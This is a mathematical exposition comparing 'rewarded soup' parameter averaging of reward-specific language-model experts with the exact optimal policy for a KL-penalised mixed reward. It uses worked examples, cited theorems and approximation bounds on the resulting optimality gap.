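# Averaging model parameters compared with the optimal policy for a mixed reward

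## The optimal policy for a mixed reward, and what averaging parameters does instead

Parameter averaging is a way to make one language model serve several goals. A developer tunes a separate copy of the same starting model for each goal, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, then averages the numbers inside the copies to get one network, called a "rewarded soup". Changing the proportions of the average shifts the balance between the goals without further training.

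Developers often tune the copies by reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For this kind of tuning, an exact formula gives the best compromise between the goals by combining the copies' probabilities. Averaging combines their parameters instead, which generally produces a different model that is worse by the standard used in tuning. Determining how much worse requires both mathematics and experiments.

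### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, π is called a policy, and the score of an answer is called its reward, r(x, y). The reward often comes from a second model, which developers train on human comparisons between answers.

Training on reward alone has a well-known defect. The policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, so the model loses the variety and fluency it started with. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and they point out that a perfect reward function would not prevent it. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty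 uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, positive otherwise, and infinite if π gives nonzero probability to an answer that has zero probability under π_ref.

Now take several rewards r_1, …, r_n and reward weights w_1, …, w_n that are non-negative and sum to 1. The mixed reward is r_w = Σ_i w_i r_i, and the objective is

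J_w(π) = E_π[Σ_i w_i r_i] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where E_π is the mean over answers that π produces, and where both terms are averages over prompts. The positive number β sets the price of a nat. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, describe what goes wrong at either end: a large β keeps the model so close to the reference that training achieves little, and a small one lets it exploit flaws in the reward at the expense of coherent text. "Optimal" in what follows always means optimal for a given β and a given reference.

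### The optimum, and the cost of missing it

Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. The objective is then a single sum over answers:

J_w(π) = Σ_y π(y) [r_w(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

= −β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r_w(y)/β))]

The denominator inside the logarithm is positive for every answer the reference allows, but it does not sum to 1. Let Z_w = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r_w(y)/β) be its total. Dividing by Z_w gives a proper distribution,

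π_w*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r_w(y)/β) / Z_w

and substituting this back into the objective gives

J_w(π) = β log Z_w − β KL(π‖π_w*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π_w*. So π_w* is the unique best policy, its score is β log Z_w, and every other policy falls short of it by

J_w(π_w*) − J_w(π) = β KL(π‖π_w*)

That shortfall is the optimality gap. The relation is exact and holds for any policy, whether it was trained, produced by averaging parameters or chosen at random. Over many prompts, the gap is the average of the gaps on each prompt.

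These are old results with several proofs. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, in which the reference is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence and the optimum is the posterior. *BASIS* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning models, derives the same optimum by setting the derivative of a Lagrangian to zero, and notes that this stationary point is the global maximum because the objective is concave. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, define suboptimality as the same shortfall in J. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) argues that divergence from the optimum is a sensible measure for comparing training methods, since the objective is a constant minus a multiple of that divergence.

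The gap, which is the divergence from π to the optimum, is easy to confuse with the penalty in the objective, which is the divergence from π to the reference. A good policy accepts some penalty in exchange for reward, but any gap is a loss. For a real language model, neither Z_w nor π_w* can be computed directly, since both involve a sum over every possible text. Experiments therefore tend to report rewards rather than the gap.

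### Why the optimum is a geometric mixture

Suppose that for each reward r_i there is an expert π_i, a model tuned from the shared reference on that reward alone, and suppose that each expert is exactly optimal for its own reward at the same β. The formula for the optimum, rearranged, then gives exp(r_i/β) = Z_i π_i/π_ref, where Z_i is that expert's own normalising constant. Putting this into π_w* gives

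π_w*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) Π_i (π_i(y)/π_ref(y))^(w_i) = π_ref(y)^(1 − Σ w_i) Π_i π_i(y)^(w_i)

The constants Z_i are the same for every answer, so they cancel when the distribution is normalised. The reward weights sum to 1, so the exponent on π_ref is zero and the reference cancels too. The optimal policy is therefore a geometric mixture, proportional to the product of the experts' probabilities, each raised to its reward weight. Its logarithm is a weighted average of the experts' log-probabilities, plus a constant: log π_w* = Σ_i w_i log π_i + constant. Liu and colleagues give this derivation in an appendix, and *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses it to predict what reinforcement learning on a new reward would produce, without running the training.

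This formula requires every expert to be trained with the same β. If expert i had its own value β_i, its exponent would be w_i β_i/β. The exponents would no longer have to sum to 1, so the reference policy would reappear in the formula.

The assumption that every expert is exactly optimal does less harm than one might expect, even though no training run is perfect. Any expert that keeps some probability on every answer the reference allows is exactly optimal for *some* reward, namely β log(π_i/π_ref). Hamidieh and colleagues describe their method as composing these implicit rewards. The geometric mixture of imperfect experts is therefore still the best policy for the weighted sum of their implicit rewards. If it does badly on the intended rewards, the cause is the experts' training rather than the method of combining them.

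The mixture is a distribution over whole answers, but a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Output mixing approximates the mixture in practice by running all the experts side by side and combining their next-token log-probabilities at each step. Hamidieh and colleagues note that this does not in general produce the same distribution, because output mixing normalises at every step while the exact formula normalises once. This difference is separate from any that averaging parameters introduces.

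### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Answer A scores well on the first reward and zero on the second, B does the reverse, and C scores fairly well on both. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the scores for (A, B, C) be r_1 = (log 16, 0, log 9) ≈ (2.77, 0, 2.20) and r_2 = (0, log 16, log 9) ≈ (0, 2.77, 2.20). The reference policy is uniform and β = 1.

The two experts then give answers A, B and C probabilities proportional to (16, 1, 9) and (1, 16, 9). At equal reward weights, the optimal policy's probability for each answer is proportional to the square root of the product of the experts' values, which is √(16·1) = 4 for A, √(1·16) = 4 for B and √(9·9) = 9 for C. Normalising gives (4, 4, 9)/17, so the compromise answer, C, gets 53%.

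An alternative is to toss a fair coin for each prompt to choose which expert answers. This averages the experts' output probabilities, giving (17, 17, 18)/52. Each expert gives C a probability of 9/26, or about 35%, so the coin toss gives C the same probability. The table compares these policies with the untrained reference and a policy that always answers C.

| Policy | A | B | C | Mean mixed reward | KL from reference | J_w | Optimality gap |
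|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.657 | 0 | 1.657 | 0.078 |
| First expert | 61.5% | 3.8% | 34.6% | 1.667 | 0.307 | 1.360 | 0.375 |
| Coin flip | 32.7% | 32.7% | 34.6% | 1.667 | 0.0004 | 1.667 | 0.068 |
| Optimum | 23.5% | 23.5% | 52.9% | 1.816 | 0.081 | 1.735 | 0 |
| Always C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.197 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0.636 |

The coin flip's gap of 0.068 is hardly better than the 0.078 of a model with no training. One expert favors A and the other favors B, so averaging their probabilities cancels nearly everything they learned. A geometric mixture gives less weight to answers the experts disagree on. If one expert gives an answer a weight of 16 and the other gives it 1, the geometric mean is 4, while the ordinary average is 8.5. The probability this frees goes mostly to the answer that both experts weight highly.

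Always answering C earns the highest mixed reward of any policy, but it has the largest gap in the table because it moves so far from the reference. An experiment that reports only rewards can therefore make a method look better than the optimum.

### The rewarded-soup recipe

The parameter average considered here comes from *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023). We write θ for a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

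1. Starting from one shared pre-trained model, train N experts separately, one on each reward. Call their parameters θ_1, …, θ_N.
2. Form averages θ_λ = Σ_i λ_i θ_i, where the interpolation coefficients λ_i are non-negative and sum to 1. Try a number of settings of λ and keep the one that does best, on validation examples, by the reward the user cares about.
3. Run the single network with parameters θ_λ.

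The interpolation coefficients λ are a separate choice from the reward weights w. Rame and colleagues suggest setting λ equal to w when the user's weights are known, or choosing λ on held-out data.

Averaging parameters requires far fewer training runs than training a model for each mix of rewards. The direct way to serve a user with reward weights w is to train a model on the mixed reward for exactly those weights, which gives a retrained policy. Because users differ, a developer would need many of these. Covering a grid of weights with steps of 0.1 takes 11 training runs for two rewards, 66 for three and 1,001 for five, whereas a soup needs two, three and five. With a soup, the developer can also choose the compromise between rewards after training, when they can see what each setting yields.

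Output mixing shares those advantages, but Liu and colleagues note that combining two models' outputs doubles decoding time and memory. A parameter average takes no more time or memory to run than any one of the models averaged. However, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) state in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that parameter averaging requires all the models to have the same architecture and initialisation, whereas output mixing needs only a shared tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens.

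### Two working hypotheses

Averaging the parameters of two good networks is not guaranteed to produce a good network. Rame and colleagues acknowledge this and call the two assumptions behind the method "working hypotheses".

The first is linear mode connectivity. Let R_k(θ) be the expected k-th reward of the network with parameters θ. The hypothesis is that for every reward k and every choice of λ,

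R_k(Σ_i λ_i θ_i) ≥ Σ_i λ_i R_k(θ_i)

so that on each reward the averaged network does at least as well as the same average of the experts' scores. The literature on merging models generally works with something looser. In the definition that Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give, the loss along the straight line between two networks may exceed that of the worse endpoint by no more than a small tolerance.

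Either version is plausible because the models share a starting point. Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change what it computes, so two networks trained from unrelated starting points may store the same knowledge in different units, and averaging their parameters then scrambles it. Fine-tuning from a common pre-trained model keeps the units matched and the parameters close together. But a shared start is not always enough. *LEMUR* (2026) reports poor returns from averaging two control policies with the same initialisation in a simulated cheetah-running task.

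Even if this hypothesis is true, it doesn't show how close the averaged model is to π_w*. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so a policy that picks expert i at random with probability λ_i scores exactly Σ_i λ_i R_k(θ_i) on every reward. The hypothesis only requires the averaged model to match this random choice, and the coin flip in the example above was far from optimal. Meeting that requirement shows that averaging has not broken the network.

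Rame and colleagues' second, stronger hypothesis is that the averages θ_λ form a Pareto coverage set, meaning that for every combination of rewards on the Pareto front, some λ attains it. The front is the set of all Pareto-optimal networks, those for which no other network improves one reward without lowering another. If the hypothesis holds, then for any reward weights w, some λ, not necessarily equal to w, gives an average that is optimal for the mixed reward.

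Experimenters test this by plotting each method's trade-off front, the curve of reward pairs it reaches as its coefficients vary (λ for a soup, w for a series of retrained policies). In the three-answer example, the experts score about (2.47, 0.87) and (0.87, 2.47). The coin flip scores (1.67, 1.67), on the straight line between them, and the optimum scores (1.82, 1.82), outside that line. Hypervolume summarizes a front as one number, the area between the front and a fixed point. A larger area is better if the fixed point is worse than anything on the front. Rame and colleagues measure towards an ideal point beyond the front, so lower is better in their figures.

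Pareto optimality in this sense differs from optimality for J_w in two ways. First, the hypothesis covers only the rewards, not the KL penalty. In the example, "always C" reaches (2.20, 2.20) and dominates π_w* on both rewards, despite its gap of 0.636. Second, the hypothesis is relative to the networks that a given training procedure can reach. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that the true front is unknown for any realistic task, so they compare soups with retrained policies. They report support for both hypotheses on text, image and control tasks, but matching a retrained policy does not show that a soup is on the true front, because the retrained policy is also an approximation.

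### Distributions and parameters

The derivation of π_w* maximises over all probability distributions. Liu and colleagues stress this, and note that practical training instead maximises over the parameters of a network. Averaging restricts the search much further. With two experts, it can only choose points on the line segment between their parameters, in a space that may have billions of dimensions.

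The map from parameters to probabilities is not linear, and taking the average Σ_i λ_i θ_i does not correspond to multiplying probabilities together. The optimum follows a curve of distributions from the first expert to the second as w moves from one reward to the other, and the soup follows a curve between the same two endpoints as λ moves. Between the endpoints, the curves may coincide or differ, depending on how the network turns parameters into probabilities. The experts' distributions in the three-answer example do not determine their parameters, so they are not enough to work out what a parameter average of the two experts would be.

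The soup's curve may not contain the optimal policy for two reasons. The network may be unable to represent that policy with any parameters, a possibility Korbak and colleagues raise for a single reward. Or the network may be able to represent it, but only with parameters that are not an average of the experts'. Shi and colleagues show that under the KL penalty there is no guarantee that any average of the experts' parameters gives the optimal policy.

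Writing J_w(θ) for the objective at the policy with parameters θ, the possible losses line up in a chain:

J_w(π_w*) ≥ max over θ of J_w(θ) ≥ max over λ of J_w(θ_λ) ≥ J_w(θ_λ) at λ = w

The first step down comes from the limits of what the network can represent, the second from considering only averages of the experts, and the third from using the reward weights as interpolation coefficients without checking for better ones. A retrained policy has no fixed place in the chain because its training run may stop well short of the best parameters. It can therefore score below a soup even when the soup itself scores below the best parameters.

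## Exact analysis: when a parameter average is optimal and when it cannot be

### When averaging parameters averages logits

In one special case, the chain of losses disappears. A language model computes a score for each possible output, called a logit, and turns its logits z into probabilities with the softmax function, π(y) = exp(z(y)) / Σ_y' exp(z(y')). Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing. Suppose that the logits are linear in the parameters that differ between the experts. The averaged network then has logits Σ_i λ_i z_i, where z_i are the logits of expert i, and its policy is

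π(y) ∝ exp(Σ_i λ_i z_i(y)) ∝ Π_i π_i(y)^(λ_i)

This is the geometric mixture with the interpolation coefficients λ in place of the reward weights w. If the outputs are whole answers and λ = w, the parameter average is exactly the optimal policy.

The simplest network of this kind is a table that stores one logit for each answer. A more realistic one is a language model in which tuning changes only the last layer. All the experts then compute the same features h, and expert i's last layer multiplies them by a matrix W_i, so the averaged network computes the logits (Σ_i λ_i W_i)h = Σ_i λ_i W_i h. Shi and colleagues point out that this averaging is the same as output mixing. It gives the geometric mixture of the experts' next-token distributions, which is not quite the optimum over whole answers, as explained at the end of this section.

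Tuning usually changes the earlier layers too. The logits then depend on products of parameters from different layers, and averaging the parameters before multiplying them generally gives a different result from averaging the products.

### The same experts with different averages

The three-answer example shows what a single multiplication can do. The experts there give answers A, B and C probabilities proportional to (16, 1, 9) and (1, 16, 9), and the optimum at equal reward weights is (4, 4, 9)/17. Let the network have two parameters for each answer k, u_k and v_k, and let the logit be their product, u_k v_k. Each expert can produce its policy by setting both parameters to the square root of the logit it needs:

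- first expert: u = v = (√log 16, 0, √log 9)
- second expert: u = v = (0, √log 16, √log 9)

At λ = (1/2, 1/2), the averaged network has u = v = (½√log 16, ½√log 16, √log 9). Its logits are (¼ log 16, ¼ log 16, log 9) = (log 2, log 2, log 9), so its policy is (2, 2, 9)/13. For the optimal policy, the first two logits would have to be log 4 instead of log 2.

Reversing the sign of every u and v in the second expert leaves their products unchanged, so the expert's policy stays the same. But the averaged parameters become u = v = (½√log 16, −½√log 16, 0), which gives logits (log 2, log 2, 0) and the policy (2, 2, 1)/5.

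| Policy | A | B | C | Mean mixed reward | KL from reference | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 23.5% | 23.5% | 52.9% | 1.816 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Average, signs matching | 15.4% | 15.4% | 69.2% | 1.948 | 0.268 | 0.055 |
| Reference | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.657 | 0 | 0.078 |
| Average, signs reversed | 40.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 1.548 | 0.044 | 0.230 |

The second average is much worse than the untrained reference. Both experts give C a 35% chance, but their average gives it 20%. Since neither expert's policy changed, the gap must depend on how the experts store their policies in their parameters.

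The whole loss comes from searching only the line between the experts. The network can represent the optimum exactly, with u = v = (√log 4, √log 4, √log 9), but the best interpolation coefficients in both versions are still λ = (1/2, 1/2).

Like the policy that always answers C, the average with matching signs earns more reward than the optimum (1.95 on each reward against 1.82), but the extra reward does not make up for its higher KL divergence. It also easily satisfies the linear mode connectivity hypothesis, since the experts' own scores average only 1.67.

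### Why a shared starting model helps

Sign reversal is artificial, and training from a shared start tends to prevent it. Suppose both experts start from u = v = (1, 1, 1), which gives the uniform reference policy, and are trained by gradient ascent in very small steps. Each entry changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so it never reaches zero or changes sign. The experts end with the same two policies as before, but their average now has a gap of 0.023. If they start from (3, 3, 3), the gap is only 0.0004.

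The starting values matter because a product is nearly linear when its factors change by a small proportion. From (1, 1, 1), training moves the entries as far as 0.38 and 1.71, whereas from (3, 3, 3) they stay between 2.73 and 3.19. Rame and colleagues prove more generally that, for two experts, the averaged network's output differs from the average of the experts' outputs by an amount of order ‖θ_1 − θ_2‖², the squared distance between their parameters. If the outputs are logits, a soup of nearby experts is therefore close to a geometric mixture. If they are probabilities, it is close to an arithmetic mixture, but the two mixtures hardly differ when the experts are that close.

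Large networks can store the same policy in many more ways. An attention layer, which lets a language model relate each token to earlier ones, multiplies a query matrix by a key matrix. Reversing the signs of both leaves the layer's output unchanged, and Shi and colleagues used this reversal to damage a real soup without changing either expert's behavior. Reordering hidden units also preserves the policy. A network whose hidden layers have widths d_ℓ has Π_ℓ d_ℓ! possible orders (*Model Merging*, 2026), so two layers of ten units allow about 13 trillion.

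*The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) describes variance collapse, a typical symptom of averaging mismatched units. The activity of the averaged network's hidden units varies much less from input to input than that of the experts' hidden units. One remedy is to rescale and shift the units' activity to match the experts' average statistics. Another is to reorder one network's units to match the other's before averaging, but this cannot always work. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) gives an example of two networks, each with two hidden layers of two units, that classify the same points perfectly but cannot be made linearly connected by any reordering.

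A shared start usually prevents such mismatches, but it doesn't make the network linear, so some gap normally remains.

### Low-rank adapters

The multiplication in the three-answer example has a close counterpart in practice. Developers often tune a large model with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze each large matrix W_0 and add a trainable update BA, the product of two thin matrices. Rame and colleagues trained their language-model experts this way. There are two natural ways to average such experts. One averages the updates B_i A_i, which is the same as averaging the full matrices. The other averages the factors separately, and gives

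(Σ_i λ_i B_i)(Σ_j λ_j A_j) = Σ_i λ_i² B_i A_i + Σ_(i≠j) λ_i λ_j B_i A_j

With two experts and equal coefficients, each expert's own update is scaled by a quarter instead of a half. The remaining terms are cross terms, which combine one expert's B with the other's A. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026), a paper on combining adapters trained by separate users, calls these products "chimeric" because they don't match any adaptation that a user trained.

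The three-answer example follows the same algebra. Answers A and B each get a high logit from only one expert, so they have no cross terms and their logits shrink to a quarter. Both experts raise C, so its cross terms bring the logit back to log 9. Reversing one expert's signs makes the cross terms negative, and they cancel C's logit completely.

Adapters allow many more changes of this kind than sign reversals. *Online Statistical Inference for Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Data* (2023) notes that the factors BQ and Q⁻¹A give the same update as B and A for every invertible matrix Q. An average of the factors therefore depends on which version each training run reaches. Averaging the updates instead avoids this dependence, but the nonlinearity between layers remains.

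How much the cross terms hurt performance in practice is unclear. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that merging the factors separately lowers performance by more than 10% on average. But Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Reading*, argue that such comparisons can mix the effect of the cross terms with the effect of scale. Averaging the factors of N adapters equally shrinks each adapter's own update to 1/N² of its size, whereas averaging the updates shrinks it to 1/N. Summing each factor over the adapters and dividing by √N instead of N also shrinks each adapter's own update to 1/N, so the result differs from the average of the updates only by the cross terms.

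Pulici and colleagues tested this on adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each trained on one Wikipedia article. They measured how well a merged adapter answered questions with the article in the prompt, as a fraction of the score of the article's own adapter. In merges of four or more adapters, using the wrong scale lowered this fraction by 0.18 to 0.35. At the right scale, a merge with cross terms scored from 0.008 lower to 0.035 higher than an average of the updates cut down to the same rank. They accept the figure of about ten points for *Decouple and Orthogonalize*, which used eight vision tasks, as a fair measurement of cross terms. They suggest the results differ because cross terms may restore what the adapters share, as happens to answer C above, but they have not tested this.

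Neither experiment used adapters trained by reinforcement learning on different rewards, so the size of the effect in rewarded soups is still unknown. The difference matters when comparing papers, because an "average" of adapters can mean any of these operations. Pulici and colleagues used a version of PEFT, a common software library for adapters, whose merge applies the √N scaling and so includes the cross terms.

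### A proof that the optimum can lie outside the soup

Shi and colleagues' Theorem 2 states that under the KL penalty, for some choice of network, reference policy, rewards and reward weights, no average of the experts' parameters gives the optimal policy for the mixed reward, even though each expert is optimal for its own reward.

The proof uses a network with one input, fixed at 1, three hidden units and three possible answers. The hidden units apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The reference policy is uniform, β = 1, and reward i gives 1 to answer i and 0 to the others. In expert i, the parameters connecting the input to hidden unit i and hidden unit i to answer i are 1, and the others are zero. Its logits are therefore 1 for answer i and 0 for the others, so its policy is optimal for reward i.

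In the averaged network, both connections on the path to answer i have strength λ_i, so the logits are (λ_1², λ_2², λ_3²). Take reward weights w = (0, 1/3, 2/3). The optimal logits are (0, 1/3, 2/3), plus any constant t, and matching them requires

λ_1 = √t, λ_2 = √(t + 1/3), λ_3 = √(t + 2/3)

The constant t cannot be negative, since λ_1² equals t. The three coefficients add up to about 1.39 at t = 0, and they grow as t increases. Interpolation coefficients must sum to 1, so no average gives the optimal policy.

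The theorem proves that a gap exists, but not how large it is. In this example, setting λ = w gives an average with logits (0, 1/9, 4/9) and a gap of only about 0.005 nats. The best coefficients, roughly (0, 0.3, 0.7), reduce the gap only to 0.0043. The untrained reference has a gap of 0.037, so averaging achieves nearly 90% of the possible improvement.

The example also depends on which hidden units the experts use. Suppose we reorder the units so that all three experts use the first one. No expert's policy changes, but that unit now still outputs 1 in the averaged network, so the logits are (λ_1, λ_2, λ_3). Setting λ = w then gives the optimum exactly. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that typical soups are poor, because it doesn't establish which arrangement training from a shared start would produce.

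Theorem 2 also covers many penalties other than KL. For some of them, the proof uses a network whose logits are linear in its parameters. Averaging this network's parameters produces the geometric mixture, but the geometric mixture is not optimal under those penalties. The exact result at the start of this section therefore requires both linear logits and the KL penalty.

### When the experts do not determine the compromise

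Under the KL penalty, the experts contain all the information needed to construct the optimum, because β log(π_i/π_ref) recovers each reward up to a constant. Shi and colleagues' Theorem 3 concerns penalties for which the optimum cannot be constructed from the experts alone.

Shi and colleagues consider penalties of the form Σ_y π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where f is a convex function. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence. The slope of this function goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero, so it is never worthwhile to reduce an answer's probability all the way to zero. They call a function with this property a barrier. Total variation and chi-squared, two other common measures of distance, lack this property, so an expert trained with them may give an answer zero probability, and how bad the answer was can then no longer be worked out from its probability.

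Their simplest illustration has no penalty at all. There are four possible answers and two rewards:

- Answer 1 scores 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second.
- Answer 2 scores −1 on the first reward and 1 on the second.
- One of answers 3 and 4 scores 1/2 on both rewards, and the other scores 0 on both.

The first expert always gives answer 1, and the second always gives answer 2. At equal reward weights, the best policy always gives whichever of answers 3 and 4 scores 1/2. The experts are the same whether that is answer 3 or answer 4, so a rule for combining them cannot depend on which it is. Any such rule must give at least one of the two answers a probability of 1/2 or less. If that is the good answer, the combined policy's expected reward is at most 1/4, while the best policy's is 1/2. Multiplying all the rewards by a large enough number makes this gap as large as we like.

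Theorem 3 extends this to every penalty without a barrier. The argument rules out output mixing as well as parameter averaging, because the same two networks are perfect experts in both cases.

The KL penalty avoids this in principle, but a weak penalty gives nearly the same result. Rame and colleagues list a KL coefficient of 0.05 for their summarisation experiments. With β = 0.05, if one answer scores one unit below another, its relative probability is multiplied by e^(−20), about two billionths. Such an answer would almost never be sampled during training, so an expert's probabilities for good compromises may be unreliable even though the exact formula needs them.

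### Token-by-token mixing misses the optimum for whole answers

Even if averaging parameters averages the logits exactly, a language model's logits are for next tokens, and the optimal policy is a mixture over whole answers. Let h be the text so far and s a possible next token. Define

G(s|h) = Π_i π_i(s|h)^(w_i)

Output mixing divides G(s|h) by its sum over all tokens s. To find what the optimal policy does, add up the geometric mixture over every answer that begins with h followed by s, then divide by the total for every answer that begins with h. The result is

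π_w*(s|h) = G(s|h) · V(hs) / V(h), where V(h) = Σ_c Π_i π_i(c|h)^(w_i)

and c runs over all the ways to complete the text. V is a look-ahead normaliser. It equals 1 if the experts agree about everything that follows, and it falls towards 0 as they disagree. The optimal policy therefore steers away from openings that lead to disagreement, while output mixing considers only the token at hand.

In this example, each answer has two tokens and the two rewards have equal weight. Both experts choose S or D as the first token with probability 0.5 each. After S, their distributions over the second token are identical, so V = 1. After D, they give the two possible second tokens probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), so V = √0.09 + √0.09 = 0.6. The optimal policy therefore opens with D with probability 0.6/1.6 = 37.5%. Output mixing opens with D half the time, which leaves a gap of about 0.032β. A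 parameter average with linear logits has the same gap, and no choice of λ removes it, because both experts have the same first-token probabilities.

For output mixing in general, let g(h) = Σ_s G(s|h) be the normaliser at each step. Taking the ratio of the two policies gives

gap = β (log V(∅) + E[Σ_t −log g(y_<t)])

where ∅ is the empty text, y_<t is the text before token t, and the mean is over answers that output mixing produces. V(∅) involves every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for a real model. But its logarithm is never positive, so the second term alone is an upper bound, which a developer can estimate while running the experts. The bound may be loose. In the two-token example it is 0.255β, eight times the true gap.

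*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference in GPT-2, a small language model. They gave it two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two resulting distributions to find people who fit both. They scored 200 generated completions twice, first normalising at every token and then only once over whole completions. The token-level product put too much probability on "a great guy", whose opening word is likely under both prompts, and too little on "Carl Sagan". They also compared both scores with GPT-2's probabilities after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for the whole-completion product and 0.090 for the token-level one. The experiment used two prompts in place of tuned experts, and experts tuned from one model on different rewards may disagree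 less.

The same correction arises with a single model. Raising a model's probabilities to a power greater than 1 shifts probability toward its most likely outputs, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that doing this token by token gives a different distribution from doing it to whole answers. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) derives the missing factor for each token, which depends on how likely its possible continuations are. According to *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), the whole-answer version favors tokens whose continuations are more concentrated. In a two-token example in *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), answers that begin with a token whose continuation is uncertain get a total probability of 0.213 when whole-answer probabilities are squared, and 0.308 when the squaring is done token by token.

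Shi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing tokens one at a time may hurt their output-mixing method. Chan and colleagues reduce the error with sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial answers in parallel and repeatedly drops the less promising ones. As the number of partial answers grows, this method approaches the whole-answer mixture but requires more computation.

Output mixing itself falls short of the optimal policy, so a soup could outperform it. A parameter average that differs from the token-level mixture may be closer to the optimal policy or further from it. In the two-token example, a soup that started with D 40% of the time and otherwise matched output mixing would be better than output mixing.

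## Approximation theory: how large the gap can be

Two approximations estimate how far a parameter average falls short of the optimum. One treats the experts as close together in parameter space, and the other treats each reward as a quadratic function of the parameters.

### Experts that are close together

Two experts have parameters θ_1 and θ_2, with δ = θ_2 − θ_1. The soup is θ_λ = (1 − λ)θ_1 + λθ_2, and the reward weights are (1 − w, w), with λ = w for now. If the model makes a single choice, such as one next token, and each expert is exactly optimal for its own reward at the same β, then the optimal policy for the mixed reward has the averaged logits (1 − λ)z(θ_1) + λz(θ_2), and the soup is optimal if its logits match them.

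Follow the logit of one answer along the straight line from θ_1 to θ_2. If it changes at a constant rate, its value at θ_λ is exactly the average of its values at the ends. If it bends, the two differ, and to second order

z(θ_λ) − [(1 − λ)z(θ_1) + λz(θ_2)] ≈ −½ λ(1 − λ) δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of that logit with respect to the parameters. The first derivatives cancel, which leaves the error of order ‖δ‖² in Rame and colleagues' Lemma 4. An exact version, which Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, derive for a network's outputs, replaces H with an average of the second derivatives along the whole line, weighted most heavily near θ_λ.

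Now call the error e(y). The soup's policy is proportional to π_w*(y) exp(e(y)), so its cost can be found by switching the error on gradually. Let π_t be proportional to π_w*(y) exp(t·e(y)), which is the optimum at t = 0 and the soup at t = 1. Differentiating the KL divergence from π_t to the optimum with respect to t gives t·Var_t(e), where Var_t is the variance over answers drawn from π_t. Therefore

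gap = β ∫₀¹ t Var_t(e) dt ≈ (β/2) Var(e)

where the approximation holds for small errors. The variance of any quantity is at most a quarter of its squared range, so the gap is also at most β·range(e)²/8, however large the errors are. An error that is the same for every answer costs nothing.

Since e grows with the square of the distance between the experts, the gap grows with the fourth power of that distance, so halving the distance divides the gap by 16.

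The three-answer network from the previous section, whose logits are products u_k v_k, provides a test of the fourth-power rule. Training from (1, 1, 1) leaves the two experts 2.65 apart, and training from (3, 3, 3) leaves them 0.94 apart. Only the distance differs, because the experts' policies are the same in both cases and the second derivatives of a product are constant. The distance falls by a factor of 2.83, so under the rule the gap should fall by a factor of 64. The actual gap falls from 0.0231 to 0.00037, a factor of 62.

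Only the difference between the experts enters the formula, so any movement away from the reference that they share adds nothing to δ, however large it is. While updates are small, each expert's distance from the reference and δ are both roughly proportional to 1/β, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The gap is then proportional to β·(1/β)⁴ = 1/β³, so halving β makes it about eight times larger.

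Expected rewards are more sensitive than the gap, since they change at order ‖δ‖² (Lemma 4, second part) while the gap is of order ‖δ‖⁴. The two results are consistent because J_w is flat at its maximum, so a small departure from the optimum can change the reward noticeably, but the KL penalty changes by almost the same amount. In the network trained from (3, 3, 3), the soup's expected mixed reward is 0.011 higher than the optimum's, a difference about 30 times the soup's gap.

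When the experts are close, choosing the wrong interpolation coefficient causes a much larger loss than bending does. If λ differs from w, the logits shift by (λ − w)(z(θ_2) − z(θ_1)), which is proportional to the distance between the experts. The resulting loss is about (β/2)(λ − w)² Var(z(θ_2) − z(θ_1)), so it grows with the square of that distance and shrinks far more slowly than the loss from bending as the experts get closer. In the same network, using λ = 0.6 at equal reward weights causes a loss of 0.018, nearly 50 times the gap at λ = 0.5.

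### Long answers and large updates

A language model chooses hundreds of tokens in one answer, and the losses add up. The KL divergence from the soup to output mixing is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. A loss of 0.0004β per token comes to 0.2β over 500 tokens. For answers of fixed length, output mixing's own error also grows with the square of the difference between the experts, so the fourth-power rule still holds, but with a constant that depends on length. The two errors add before the variance is taken, so they may partly cancel or reinforce each other.

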